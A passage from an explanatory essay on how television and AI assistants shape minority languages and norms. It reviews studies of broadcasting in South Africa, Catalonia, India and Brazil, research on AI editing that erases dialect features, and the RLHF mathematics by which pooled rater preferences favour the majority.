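Television can also bring a minority language into the home. After apartheid, South Africa's government adopted eleven official languages, nine of them African, and let schools choose which to teach in. The state broadcaster, SABC, carried programmes in several of these languages and promoted the "Rainbow Nation", the idea that different peoples could share one country without becoming alike. In *Essays on Racial and Gender Discrimination in Developing Countries*, Hara (2022) studied what happened as new transmitters extended SABC's coverage, using terrain to determine which places gained a signal and when, then comparing changes there with changes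 elsewhere.

Where television arrived, primary schools made more use of pupils' native languages, and votes for parties that favoured national unity rose. Hara contrasts this with earlier studies, by Blouin and Mukand and by Russo, in which broadcasts promoted assimilation. The broadcasters' differing aims may explain the contrast. A school's choice of language is a public decision that affects children, so the finding on schools goes beyond what people told an interviewer. It does not show that families spoke those languages more at home, or that the change came from the use of a language on screen rather than the message about diversity.

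The evidence from Catalonia is weaker. TV3, a Catalan-language channel, went on air around Barcelona in September 1983 and reached about two thirds of Catalan municipalities by April 1984. *Television and electoral results in Catalonia* (Durán, 2018) reports that the share of people who understood Catalan rose from 88.3 percent in 1981 to 96.4 percent in 1986 in those municipalities, and from 90.3 to 92.9 percent in the others.

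Durán reports this difference of about five and a half points only as background. The municipalities with early coverage were larger, closer to Barcelona and home to more people born outside Catalonia, who had the most to learn. Bilingual schooling also began in 1983. Most of the remaining places received TV3 well before 1986, so the comparison is between early and late access. At most, it suggests that a station in the minority language can help newcomers understand that language, not that it persuades them to speak it to their children.

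### Cable television in Indian villages

Values are harder to measure than words, and the best-known attempt to measure television's effect on them comes from rural India. Until the 1990s, Indian television showed mainly government programmes about news and development. Then local entrepreneurs began buying satellite dishes and running cables to nearby houses, which brought in soap operas about rich families in cities such as Mumbai. The women in these soap operas often worked outside the home, ran businesses and controlled money. They also had more education and fewer children than most village women who watched them.

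*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) uses data from 2,700 households in four Indian states and Delhi, surveyed every year from 2001 to 2003. Every household included someone aged 50 or over, and interviewers spoke to all women aged 15 and older. Cable arrived in 21 of the 180 sampled communities during the survey. The communities that adopted cable tended to be richer and more densely populated, so Jensen and Oster used difference-in-differences, as Fouka did for the ban on German, comparing changes in women's answers there with changes elsewhere.

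The interviewers asked women in which situations it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and whether they needed permission to go to the market or visit friends. They also asked whether the women took part in decisions about health care and major purchases, and whether they wanted their next child to be a boy. After cable arrived, women accepted beating in fewer situations, reported more autonomy and were less likely to prefer a son. More girls enrolled in school, and fewer women became pregnant.

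Jensen and Oster calculated that cable closed between 45 and 70 percent of the gap between rural and urban attitudes and behaviour, and had about the same effect as five years of schooling. On average, villages had received cable only six or seven months before the interviewers returned. Villages that gained cable in the last year of the survey had not already been changing faster, which counts against the explanation that modernizing villages bought more televisions. Effects were largest where attitudes had been least favourable to women, as one would expect if the serials influenced viewers by showing an unfamiliar way of life.

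Women may have learned from television what an educated interviewer would like to hear. Enrolment and pregnancy are harder to misreport, so the argument depends heavily on them. But a fall in pregnancies over a few months could mean that couples were postponing children without wanting fewer, and Jensen and Oster found that most of the fall came from longer gaps between births.

### What remained after the replication

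Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the published results using the original data and code. When they divided the women by education, they found that cable had no effect on the measures of women's status among those with no schooling, who made up 53.8 percent of the women in the survey. Jensen and Oster had mentioned that effects were larger for educated women, but not that this majority had shown no change.

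The finding on violence also depended heavily on one of six questions. Interviewers had asked whether it was acceptable for a man to beat his wife for misusing household money or spending it on herself, but Jensen and Oster described the question as being about her family failing to provide expected money or jewellery. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones removed this question, the effect shrank and became only marginally significant. The effect disappeared when they counted only women who rejected beating in every situation.

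The results on autonomy held in their original form but were less consistent when Iversen and Palmer-Jones separated a woman's freedom to decide for herself from her ordinary household duties. The evidence on school enrolment was weaker still. With only 21 places gaining cable, the survey had little *statistical power*, meaning it would usually miss a modest effect. Statistically significant results from such a study are more likely than usual to be false positives or exaggerations.

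After the replication, it is still plausible that some women with schooling came to describe their freedom differently, but there is much less support for a rapid transformation of village life. Such a change would not necessarily be a loss, since many of these women may have welcomed it. The replication also suggests that a message can reach everyone in a village without affecting everyone. Perhaps women without schooling found the serials harder to follow or too remote from their own lives, or had less power to act on what they saw. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

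### Soap operas and small families in Brazil

The evidence from Brazil covers a longer period of exposure and concerns the number of children women had, which people cannot easily exaggerate in an interview. Between 1970 and 1991 the average number of children per Brazilian woman fell from almost six to about three, although the government ran no campaign for smaller families. Over the same years the television network Globo expanded across the country. Its evening soap operas, the *telenovelas*, drew huge audiences and mostly portrayed small, prosperous urban families. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) examined the telenovelas that Globo showed at peak times from 1965 to 1999. They found that about 70 percent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children, and most of the rest had one.

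La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea compared births in areas that received Globo's signal at different times, using census records to date the births. Where the signal was available, a woman's chance of having a child in a given year was about half a percentage point lower, or roughly 5 percent. Television therefore accounts for only a small part of Brazil's decline in births. The effect was strongest among poorer women and those in the middle and later years of childbearing, who seem to have had fewer births more because they stopped having children earlier than because they started later.

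Television might reduce births without changing anyone's values. Caria (2025), in *The Remote Control of fertility*, found that births also fell when Italy switched to digital television, which gave viewers more channels. The paper considers whether people simply spent their time differently. This explanation is less convincing for Brazil, where parents in areas with Globo's signal were much more likely to name their children after characters in that year's telenovelas, which suggests that the programs did more than take up their time.

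In India the women without schooling did not change, whereas in Brazil poorer women changed most. One possible reason is that Indian villagers had had cable for months, while many Brazilians had watched telenovelas for years, in a language that nearly all of them spoke at home. The two studies also measured different things, and a woman can decide to have three children instead of five without claiming more authority over her husband. But Jensen and Oster note that anthropologists working in small Brazilian communities found that television seemed most influential in its first years, when people watched it intently and together. If so, the Indian survey took place when an effect was most likely, and it still found no effect on the status measures for women without schooling, who were the majority.

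### Voters who kept their minds

Catalans have long argued over whether TV3 turned its viewers into nationalists. The party federation Convergència i Unió (CiU), which led the Catalan government, created the station and largely ran it afterwards. In the 1984 regional election, a few months after TV3 began, CiU's share of the vote rose from 28 to 47 percent.

Durán compared municipalities that had TV3 by election day with those still waiting for a transmitter. Turnout rose by 6.8 to 8.4 percentage points more where people could watch the station, but CiU's vote share did not rise more there. Its average share across municipalities went from 34.1 to 64.5 percent in those with TV3 and from 33 to 65.3 percent in those without, so it gained support everywhere for other reasons. (These averages are higher than the regional result because they give villages and cities equal weight.) A study of Catalans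 in 2004 and 2005 likewise found no effect of TV3 on whether people felt Catalan or Spanish, but by then everyone could receive the channel, so there was no unexposed group for comparison.

No municipality had received TV3 for more than about eight months, so the study doesn't show what decades of viewing might do. That was still longer than the average Indian village had had cable. Perhaps people are more guarded towards a station they associate with a party than towards a soap opera, which doesn't seem meant to persuade them. Catalan viewers also had an established view of CiU and could talk about politics with neighbours who disagreed. News in their own language may have given them a reason to vote without giving most of them information that would change their choice.

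### What shields an audience

Norris and Inglehart (2009) argue in *Cosmopolitan Communications* that fears of foreign media destroying national cultures are exaggerated, because several "firewalls" limit the media's influence. Some countries restrict trade in films and programmes, and some censor the media. In poor countries, many people lack the equipment or money to use foreign media. The last firewall is that people learn their basic values early from family and community, and later judge what they see on a screen by those values. In values surveys from roughly 1981 to 2005, Norris and Inglehart found little sign that countries had grown more alike as their media became more open.

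This is good evidence against rapid convergence between countries, but weaker evidence that minorities within a country will keep their norms. Trade barriers and censorship at a state's borders don't shield a minority from the majority living inside them. The serials that reached Indian villages came mostly from Indian cities. National averages could also stay far apart while groups within each country became more similar. Poverty limits some minorities' exposure to the media, but only until they can afford phones and connections, and few communities would choose to stay poor to avoid that exposure.

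Early upbringing is therefore the main barrier a minority can count on, and how well it held depended on what people watched. Most of the changes came with entertainment that followed the same characters for months or years and seldom seemed to give advice. Albanians wanted to follow the shows, Glaswegian teenagers cared about people in *EastEnders*, and Brazilians liked telenovela characters enough to name their children after them. TV3's political influence was much less evident, even though many Catalans were eager to watch a channel in their own language. The South African broadcasts are an exception, since the broadcaster was open about its purpose and seems to have partly achieved it. But that purpose was to encourage people to value languages they already spoke, so their upbringing may have made them more receptive to the message.

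Audiences also changed more readily when they could do something with what they had seen. Italian became valuable to educated Albanians once they could emigrate, and London sounds were useful to Glaswegian teenagers who wanted to look tough to one another. Brazilian women were able to have smaller families. But a village woman in India with no schooling or income might admire an independent businesswoman on screen and be unable to imitate her.

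If usefulness matters this much, an assistant has an advantage over any soap opera because it fits its advice to the user's problem. It may have a weaker emotional hold, although some people become attached to chatbots. A good upbringing might lead the man in Taiwan to reject advice that seems rude to an elder, but values learned in childhood do not always prevail over an attractive alternative. Most of the Brazilian parents who had small families had grown up in large ones.

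## The belief in one correct language, and how AI editing acts on it

Parents may stop passing on a way of speaking because they have come to see it as bad language. This reflects what linguists call *standard-language ideology*, the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are faulty versions of it. Rosina Lippi-Green, who studied it in the United States, describes a bias towards an "abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language" that schools, the media and the courts promote. The ideology is relevant to AI assistants because people often use them to correct their writing, and correcting a text requires some idea of what is correct.

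### How one variety becomes the correct one

The process begins when someone writes the rules down. In *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, which presents ideas he developed with Lesley Milroy, James Milroy (2007) explains that standardizing a language means accepting only one form where speakers use several. English speakers say both "you were" and "you was", and grammar books accept only the first, though either would work. Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary allowed both "soap" and "sope", but "sope" is now considered a spelling mistake.

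Which form of a language comes to be seen as correct usually depends on who uses it. Milroy thinks the main influence comes from people who communicate widely for a living, such as lawyers, journalists and business people, rather than from the aristocracy. In the chapter *Standard Language Myth*, Lippi-Green describes a dictionary editor who listens to interviews, news and talk shows to learn how people pronounce words. According to the dictionary's preface, there is no objective standard apart from the usage of educated speakers. This is circular, because people also judge how educated someone is by how correctly they speak.

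Institutions then reward the chosen variety. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1991), in *Language and Symbolic Power*, compared this to a market in which some ways of speaking earn better marks, better jobs and more respect than others. Village speech was good enough while villagers dealt mostly with one another, but it lost value when France introduced qualifications recognised nationwide and began hiring for state jobs based on them. Bourdieu gives more weight to this link between schools and jobs than to the schools alone. He sees the same devaluation in marriage, where peasants who had been good matches in their own villages often ended up single.

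When a language variety loses status, its speakers tend to accept that it is worth less. Bourdieu cites research by the linguist William Labov in which people from different social classes pronounced "r" differently but agreed on which pronunciation was better. Labov also found that recent immigrants were especially severe on nonstandard accents, including their own. People who feel this way correct themselves as they talk, or say nothing. Some correct their children too. French parents who spoke a dialect began speaking French at home, or made their children speak it, hoping they would do better at school.

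This process requires neither a ban nor hostility. Bourdieu argues that a law can at best make people learn a language, not use it in all parts of their lives. The survival of Catalan under Franco supports this. Even with a friendly bank manager, a farmer may be unable to get his words out, because he has learned from years of small embarrassments how his speech sounds to such people. Bourdieu says that the farmer is neither forced nor quite free. This part of the theory is hard to test, because a parent who switches languages out of shame looks much like one who switches after calmly weighing job prospects. The theory is also based mainly on French and English, and may fit languages without a strong standard less well.

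### One message, before and after

Suppose a junior clerk in Pune needs a senior official to approve a form, and writes, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives this sentence as an example of Indian professional English, in which "revert" means "reply". After an AI edit, it becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly."

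The edited sentence makes the same request, but to an Indian reader "kindly" shows respect for someone of higher rank, and "do the needful" appeals to the duties that come with the official's position. Without these phrases, the request could be addressed to an equal or even a subordinate. The clerk may not notice the loss, since she only wanted to check her grammar. An American reader would not feel that anything was missing and might have found the original odd.

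Other varieties have similar signals. In Nigerian English, "my dear" can express solidarity between members of a community, and in Singapore the particle "lah" adjusts how forceful a remark sounds. Someone who knows only standard English could easily mistake either for clutter.

### How much editing removes

Navneet and colleagues call this loss "cultural ghosting". To measure it, they listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, about a third of them American texts for comparison. Five small open models rewrote each text under three different instructions. The main measure is:

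identity erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the edit) / markers in the original

The model removed all three markers from the clerk's message, so the message's rate is 1. If the model had kept "revert back", the rate would have been 0.67.

The study's main figure, an average erasure rate of 10.3 percent, is misleadingly low. The 1,490 texts contained only 624 markers, and the averages seem to count a text with no markers as one that lost none. A direct count shows that the models removed 53.1 percent of the markers when told to make a text "more professional & grammatically correct". They removed 37.1 percent of distinctive words, 56.3 percent of distinctive grammatical forms (such as "discuss about") and 71.5 percent of expressions of politeness and social position. The last figure matters most for norms, because these expressions show how a writer should treat an elder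 or a superior.

An instruction to be "more professional" invites some of these changes, but asking only for better clarity and grammar lowered the average erasure rate by just 19 percent. When the instruction also asked the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions", the rate was 29 percent lower than with the "more professional" instruction, which still leaves about 70 percent of the loss. Some of this improvement was superficial, because a model would keep "kindly" in a sentence where it no longer conveyed deference.

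The study also used software to score how well each edit kept the original's meaning, by converting both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. Mistral-7B scored highest for meaning but removed the most markers. Qwen3-8B removed the fewest but scored lowest for meaning, so a model can leave markers alone and still edit poorly. No Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian readers judged the results, and the models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the percentages may not hold for the leading assistants of late 2026.

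### When everyone's writing is polished

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of writers in general, using seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. It first tracks Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards. In all three, the texts became more alike in complexity after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For the stories and abstracts, but not the news, the share of text that a detection program attributed to AI helped predict the later fall in variation. This suggests that AI may have contributed, but the abstracts had been growing more alike before ChatGPT, and many other things changed in those years.

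To isolate the effect of editing, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT. The meaning hardly changed, but they report that variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. The abstracts became more varied, however, when Llama 3 corrected their grammar.

They then tested how much a text still revealed about its author. They trained programs called classifiers to guess an author's age group, gender, political party, personality, empathy or moral values, using writing by people whose traits were known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifiers' scores were between 0.05 and 0.09 lower on the rewritten texts. For age group, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 expected from guessing. The classifiers still detected the other traits better than chance.

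The errors were also skewed. After rewriting, the classifiers more often mistook Republicans for Democrats, women for men and younger people for older ones. Polishing therefore made people's writing more like that of particular groups, as well as more like one another's. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the classifiers were trained only on unpolished text, and a classifier trained on polished text might find clues that these missed. But friends and relatives also know a person from unpolished writing, so polishing could mislead them in the same way.

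Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding these clues can protect people from surveillance and discrimination. An applicant whose English reveals that they come from a poor neighbourhood may be glad to hide it. The study did not test speakers of minority languages or dialects, and the models it used are several generations old. It supports the claim that AI editing reduces variation in style, but the evidence on particular communities comes from smaller studies.

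### How models treat speakers of other varieties

An assistant can also drop a dialect's features when it replies to a message rather than editing it. In 2024 Fleisig and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in standard American and British English and in eight other varieties. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that replies to messages in each of the eight had at least 84 percent fewer of that variety's features than the messages did. The reduction was over 96 percent for Jamaican, Singaporean, Scottish and African American English.

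Replying in standard English is not in itself a correction. A Scottish council also answers letters in standard English, and few people mind. It is more troubling that native speakers rated replies to the other varieties 10 percent worse for comprehension, 12 percent worse for condescension and 22 percent worse for demeaning content than replies to standard English. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) gives slightly different figures for the same research. Even when the model imitated the user's variety, speakers still found demeaning content more often than in replies to standard English.

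Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether models judge people by their dialect. They used a *matched-guise* test, in which models saw similar content in two varieties of English and judged the speaker of each. The models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English in judgments about employability, criminality and personality. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) notes that this prejudice persisted even in models whose open racial bias had decreased. Bourdieu's account would predict this, since people who would never openly rank races often rank ways of speaking without hesitation.

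*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also tests six newer open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on 17,479 tweets. The test splits each tweet in two and compares how probable a model finds two versions of the second half:

score = log P(dialect ending | dialect opening) − log P(standard ending | dialect opening)

A positive score means the model favours continuing in the user's own variety. All six models tended to favour the standard variety instead. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Using several negatives to express one, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this preference most strongly. But an AI model had written the standard versions, and machine-written text may be easier for language models to predict than any real tweet. Part of the preference could therefore be for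 machine-written text rather than for the standard variety.

Tests of reward models, which developers use to score answers during preference tuning, have less consistent results. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites Mire and colleagues (2025), who found a preference for standard English in these models. However, when *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared ten reward models' scores for single tokens, tokens that occur only in a dialect scored higher than those that occur only in standard American English, with one exception. Perhaps the bias appears only in whole sentences, where word order and grammar matter. *DialectLLM* (2026), which covers nine varieties of English, suggests that many failures begin earlier, when a model misidentifies the variety. A model that mistakes Irish English for American English would treat Irish English grammar as errors.

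### The same steps without a school

An assistant can lead people through much of the process Bourdieu described. The first part of that process, codification, no longer requires a dictionary, because a model learns which forms are usual from its training text and from the raters who judge its answers. Ugwuanyi argues that raters told to reward correctness end up enforcing standard English, even when their own English differs from it.

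The reward can be as simple as better service. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested models on transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. Before instruction and preference tuning, the models rarely guessed the word, and they did about equally well for American, Indian and Nigerian players. Tuning improved results for all three groups in several of the models, but it helped Americans most, and the gap grew from about 1 percentage point to as much as 17. These models are old and small, but if a gap like this persists, people will learn to write to an assistant in standard English for the same reason that French parents wanted their children to speak French. Smith and colleagues call this "digital code switching".

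Next, people may start to judge their own writing by the edited version. A clerk who sees the AI delete "kindly" every day may conclude that the word was wrong. No study described here followed users long enough to find out whether this happens. Experiments on people who write with AI have mostly measured what they produce during a session or soon after. It is also unclear whether a writer who has learned to avoid "kindly" would correct her children for using it.

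Other people's reactions can add to the pressure, as the quarrel over the word "delve" showed. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians and Indians replied that they had learned such words at school, and one recalled that teachers there had flogged pupils for speaking their home languages. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of news text and found that "delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria was not near the top, although some commentators had traced the word to Nigerian workers who helped train ChatGPT. The phrase's overall frequency nearly tripled in 2023. Those who replied to Graham had learned formal English because their schools demanded it, and now it made their writing sound machine-generated.

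### What a standard is good for

Milroy criticizes the ideology but still compares a standard language to standard weights and measures. People across a large area can understand it, and laws and contracts need wording that everyone reads the same way. If the clerk in Pune applies to a firm in London, a recruiter may hold "do the needful" against her. That would be unfair, but editing the phrase out might get her the interview. Milroy observes that employers can still openly reject people for their language but not for their class or ethnicity, so the edit gives her a real advantage while that prejudice lasts.

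Many users want standard language. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English preferred chatbots that used mainstream English to ones that used their own variety. These speakers might reasonably dislike a company's product imitating them. A model's imitation of a variety can also be a caricature. According to Ugwuanyi, when a researcher asked ChatGPT to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it exaggerated the variety's features and mixed in Nigerian Pidgin, which no Nigerian academic would expect in an abstract.

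Flores and Rosa (2015), in *Undoing Appropriateness*, argue that listeners often hear members of racial minorities as deviating from the standard whatever they say. If so, an applicant can give up her own style and still not improve her chances of being hired. The argument from employment is therefore stronger for an email from someone the reader cannot identify than for an interview.

Small languages need standards too, since a school can hardly teach Hakka or Breton without textbooks, and textbooks need an agreed spelling and grammar. Lane and Costa, who edited a book on standardizing minority languages, describe some communities that welcome and help create such standards and others that resist or reject them. One reason for resistance is that people already shamed for speaking a language that ranks below the national one can be shamed again when a new standard treats their own way of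 speaking it as wrong. Taiwan has several varieties of Hakka, and an assistant trained mostly on the largest, Sixian, might mark a Hailu speaker's ordinary words as errors. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about national AI projects, which may reduce the dominance of English while creating a new hierarchy among a country's own languages.

### Help on request and correction by default

Changing "kindly" to "please" helps the clerk if she asked how to sound natural to a client in London. If she asked only for a spelling check, the same edit is an unwanted correction that treats her choice of audience as a mistake. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to decide when a model should use their variety of English.

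Many requests fall between these cases. "Make this professional" leaves open whether the reader is in Pune or London, and "fix the grammar" leaves open whether "discuss about" is an error. An assistant could ask who will read the message, or keep the expression and mention that some readers may find it unusual. It should at least show what it has changed, since the clerk can't restore a word if she doesn't know it was removed. Navneet and colleagues recommend preserving a writer's variety by default and letting writers choose to keep particular phrasing. In a trial on 200 texts, they made the model copy the marked expressions where it could. This cut the erasure rate by 47 percent, a better result than they got by simply asking the model to preserve them.

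Even an explicit request may not settle whether an assistant should correct someone's English. An Indian clerk who has learned to be ashamed of her English will ask for correction even when she writes to her own colleagues, who would have found nothing wrong. Refusing to help her would be patronizing. The assistant could tell her that a sentence is normal in an Indian office but might sound odd in London, then let her choose. If Bourdieu is right, she may well choose the London version for readers in both places.

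## How training gives assistants majority norms, and how far it does

An assistant learns to prefer "please" to "kindly" in training, without a developer telling it to. It also picks up leanings on weightier matters, such as how far to trust one's family or whether freedom matters more than security. Newer models show the same Western lean as GPT-3.5, but its size depends on how researchers measure it, and researchers have seldom studied minorities within a country.

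### Pretraining text and example answers

Developers seldom publish the mix of languages in their pretraining text, so researchers infer its influence from how models behave. For Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the models behind the chatbots that Ryan and colleagues tested, outsiders know only that the text came from the open internet. Kazemi and colleagues studied how well GPT-4o reflected the values of different societies. The amount of digital material in a society's main language accounted for 44 percent of the variation (cited in Libovický, 2026, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*). Rich countries also tend to have more such material, so the figure cannot separate the effect of language from that of wealth.

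The influence extends to grammar. *I play of the cello* (2026), whose title copies a French construction into English, compares the probabilities that models assign to such copies and to native wording. English-centric models usually gave native wording the higher probability in English, but they often did not in German, Swedish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, where the alternative was wording copied from English. Models trained more on other languages often did better in those languages.

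Instruction tuning uses much less text than pretraining, so small amounts of a language can matter. Ryan and colleagues found that about 13 percent of the 1.3 million training examples for Tülu 2, a research model, were not in English, although its developers had meant to build an English assistant. After tuning, the model was better at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested, and at finding answers in a passage in six of them. It got worse at finding answers in Bengali, for which it had only 71 examples. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9 percent English, got worse at finding answers in six of the nine languages. These results are about the models' abilities, not their values.

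Developers who want more examples in a small language often translate them from English. Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026), in *Pak3H*, describe the Okapi project, which generated 158,000 instructions in English and used ChatGPT to translate them into 26 languages. To see what translation misses, they had six Pakistani students sort 4,445 instructions from a popular English collection. The students judged that 92 percent would work in Urdu without adaptation. Most of the others needed adapting, for example by replacing American driving rules with Pakistani ones. Three models answered the English and Urdu versions. All three did worse in Urdu, and the drop was larger for the instructions that had needed adapting. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and may be less accurate about Pakistan than about America, so part of the drop could be grading error.

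The 92 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a question can translate easily even when its answer depends on a custom. For example, "How do I ask my great-uncle to agree to a sale?" is easy to translate into any language, but translating the answer also carries the custom behind it into the new language.

### The raters

The results of preference tuning depend a lot on who compares the answers. The raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI reported this, but Ryan and colleagues note that most later collections of human ratings don't include a description of the raters. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research in which Ali and colleagues found that changing the mix of raters, or how developers handle disagreements among them, changes how the finished model behaves.

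Developers also use AI models as raters because they are cheaper than people. Three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues tested were trained using GPT-4's judgements. This could do harm if AI raters can't tell what people outside the mainstream prefer, and Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found signs that tuning makes models worse at this.

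They recorded models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text, for answers that raters had chosen or rejected. In standard collections of ratings, the two formed separate clusters, and tuning often moved the clusters further apart. In PRISM, a collection of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, the clusters were distinct before tuning but much less so afterwards, and in some cases the difference vanished. The published example is a model with only 1 billion parameters, so a much larger AI rater might keep the distinction.

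Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of rater more directly in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They tuned several models on a well-known set of answer pairs, once with human ratings and once with GPT's. In most cases, the models tuned on human ratings were at least as good as those tuned on GPT's at predicting how people in 59 countries answer survey questions. Neither kind of rating reliably improved the predictions.

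### How English preferences reach other languages

Ratings given in English also change how a model behaves in other languages, often for the better. For example, a developer with no Urdu raters can still make a model politer in Urdu. Hashmat and colleagues cite one study in which tuning on English preferences improved a model's answers across 23 languages, and another in which it cut one model's rate of toxic output from 46.8 to 3.9 percent.

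Opinions spread between languages in the same way. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked 15 models, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, whether they agreed with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They kept the six models whose answers were most stable when the wording changed. People's political views differ considerably between the countries where these languages are spoken, but the models' answers hardly differed by language. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

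To test whether this similarity was a coincidence, Weeber and colleagues tuned two of the models towards either the left or the right, using only party manifestos in English. The models' opinions moved almost equally in all five languages, which is good evidence that training in English causes the change in the other languages. However, all five languages are Western, and the models are fairly small.

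It is less clear which languages pass norms to which. *MET* (2026) tested how training in moral reasoning carries over from one language to another, and found that similar grammar and script helped more than similar culture. Korean and Hindi both put the verb last, and training in either one raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Chinese and Korean share a Confucian heritage, but training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. These differences are small, and they come from only a few languages. If the pattern holds more widely, a model would carry many of the norms it learns from Mandarin into Hakka, which people usually write in Chinese characters, whether or not Hakka families share those norms.

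### Why pooling raters favours the majority

Even if Hakka speakers are among the raters, their preferences may have no effect on the finished assistant because of the mathematics of preference tuning.

Raters usually see two answers to the same request and choose one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, and the score it gives an answer is called a reward. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out. It links rewards to choices as follows:

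share preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards predict an even split, and a larger gap predicts a larger majority. If a share *m* of the raters prefer A, rearranging the equation gives the gap that fits their choices:

gap = ln(m / (1 − m))

When 90 percent prefer A, the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward model still reflects the minority at this point, because a gap of 2.2 implies that 10 percent prefer the alternative.

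The minority drops out in the next step. Developers adjust the assistant to earn as much reward as possible on average, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives:

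tuned odds of A to B = original odds × e^(gap/β) = original odds × (m / (1 − m))^(1/β)

If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the tuned odds are:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 1.04 to 1 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 80 percent | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 |
| 90 percent | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | about 3.5 billion to 1 |

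The assistant gives the two answers in the same proportions as the raters chose them only when β = 1. According to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, if 51 percent of raters prefer an answer, the assistant gives it about 55 times for every time it gives the other. With no penalty (β = 0), it would give the majority's answer every time (*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, 2024).

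Preference tuning can reverse a starting model's preference for the minority's answer. Suppose the starting model favoured that answer by 10 to 1. If 90 percent of raters preferred the majority's answer and β = 0.5, the tuned model would favour the majority's answer by about 8 to 1. If the starting model had instead favoured the majority's answer by 10 to 1, the tuned model would favour it by 810 to 1. Starting models that favour the majority's answer are probably more common, since *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that instruction tuning tends to fit a model to majority behaviour before preference tuning begins.

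A person can also be in the minority in several ways at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user with unusual preferences about formality, detail and style, whose assistant matches none of them.

A small β can be reasonable because raters make mistakes. In one widely used collection, raters disagreed about 37 percent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues say that much of this is probably noise. If a tenth of raters choose the wrong answer to an arithmetic question, a developer would want the assistant to ignore them. But the formula treats them exactly like a tenth who hold a different norm, so a small β causes problems when the disagreement is real.

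The odds in the table are for a perfectly optimized model choosing between two answers. Nobody has measured odds of billions to one in an actual assistant, but there are milder signs of the same effect. When Slocum and colleagues asked a tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

### Where a minority's feedback gets lost

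The share *m* is specific to each request, and a reward model can learn different preferences for different requests. If Hakka-speaking raters judge the answers to questions in Hakka, they are the majority for those questions, and pooling works in their favour. The same is true if the conversation shows which customs the user follows. Pooling therefore does most harm when the minority's own feedback is missing, when developers have replaced it with feedback translated from another group's, or when nothing in the request identifies the user's community.

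The man in Taiwan is probably in the last situation. He writes in Mandarin, like most of his neighbours, so his question about the great-uncle looks like anyone else's. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that in such cases a group's influence depends on how often it appears in the data, even if its members agree completely.

But raters do not always have to choose between two customs. Hakka and non-Hakka raters might both like an answer that asks whether the family usually goes through a relative. A majority of raters could then train the assistant to ask, as long as the answers they rated included one like this.

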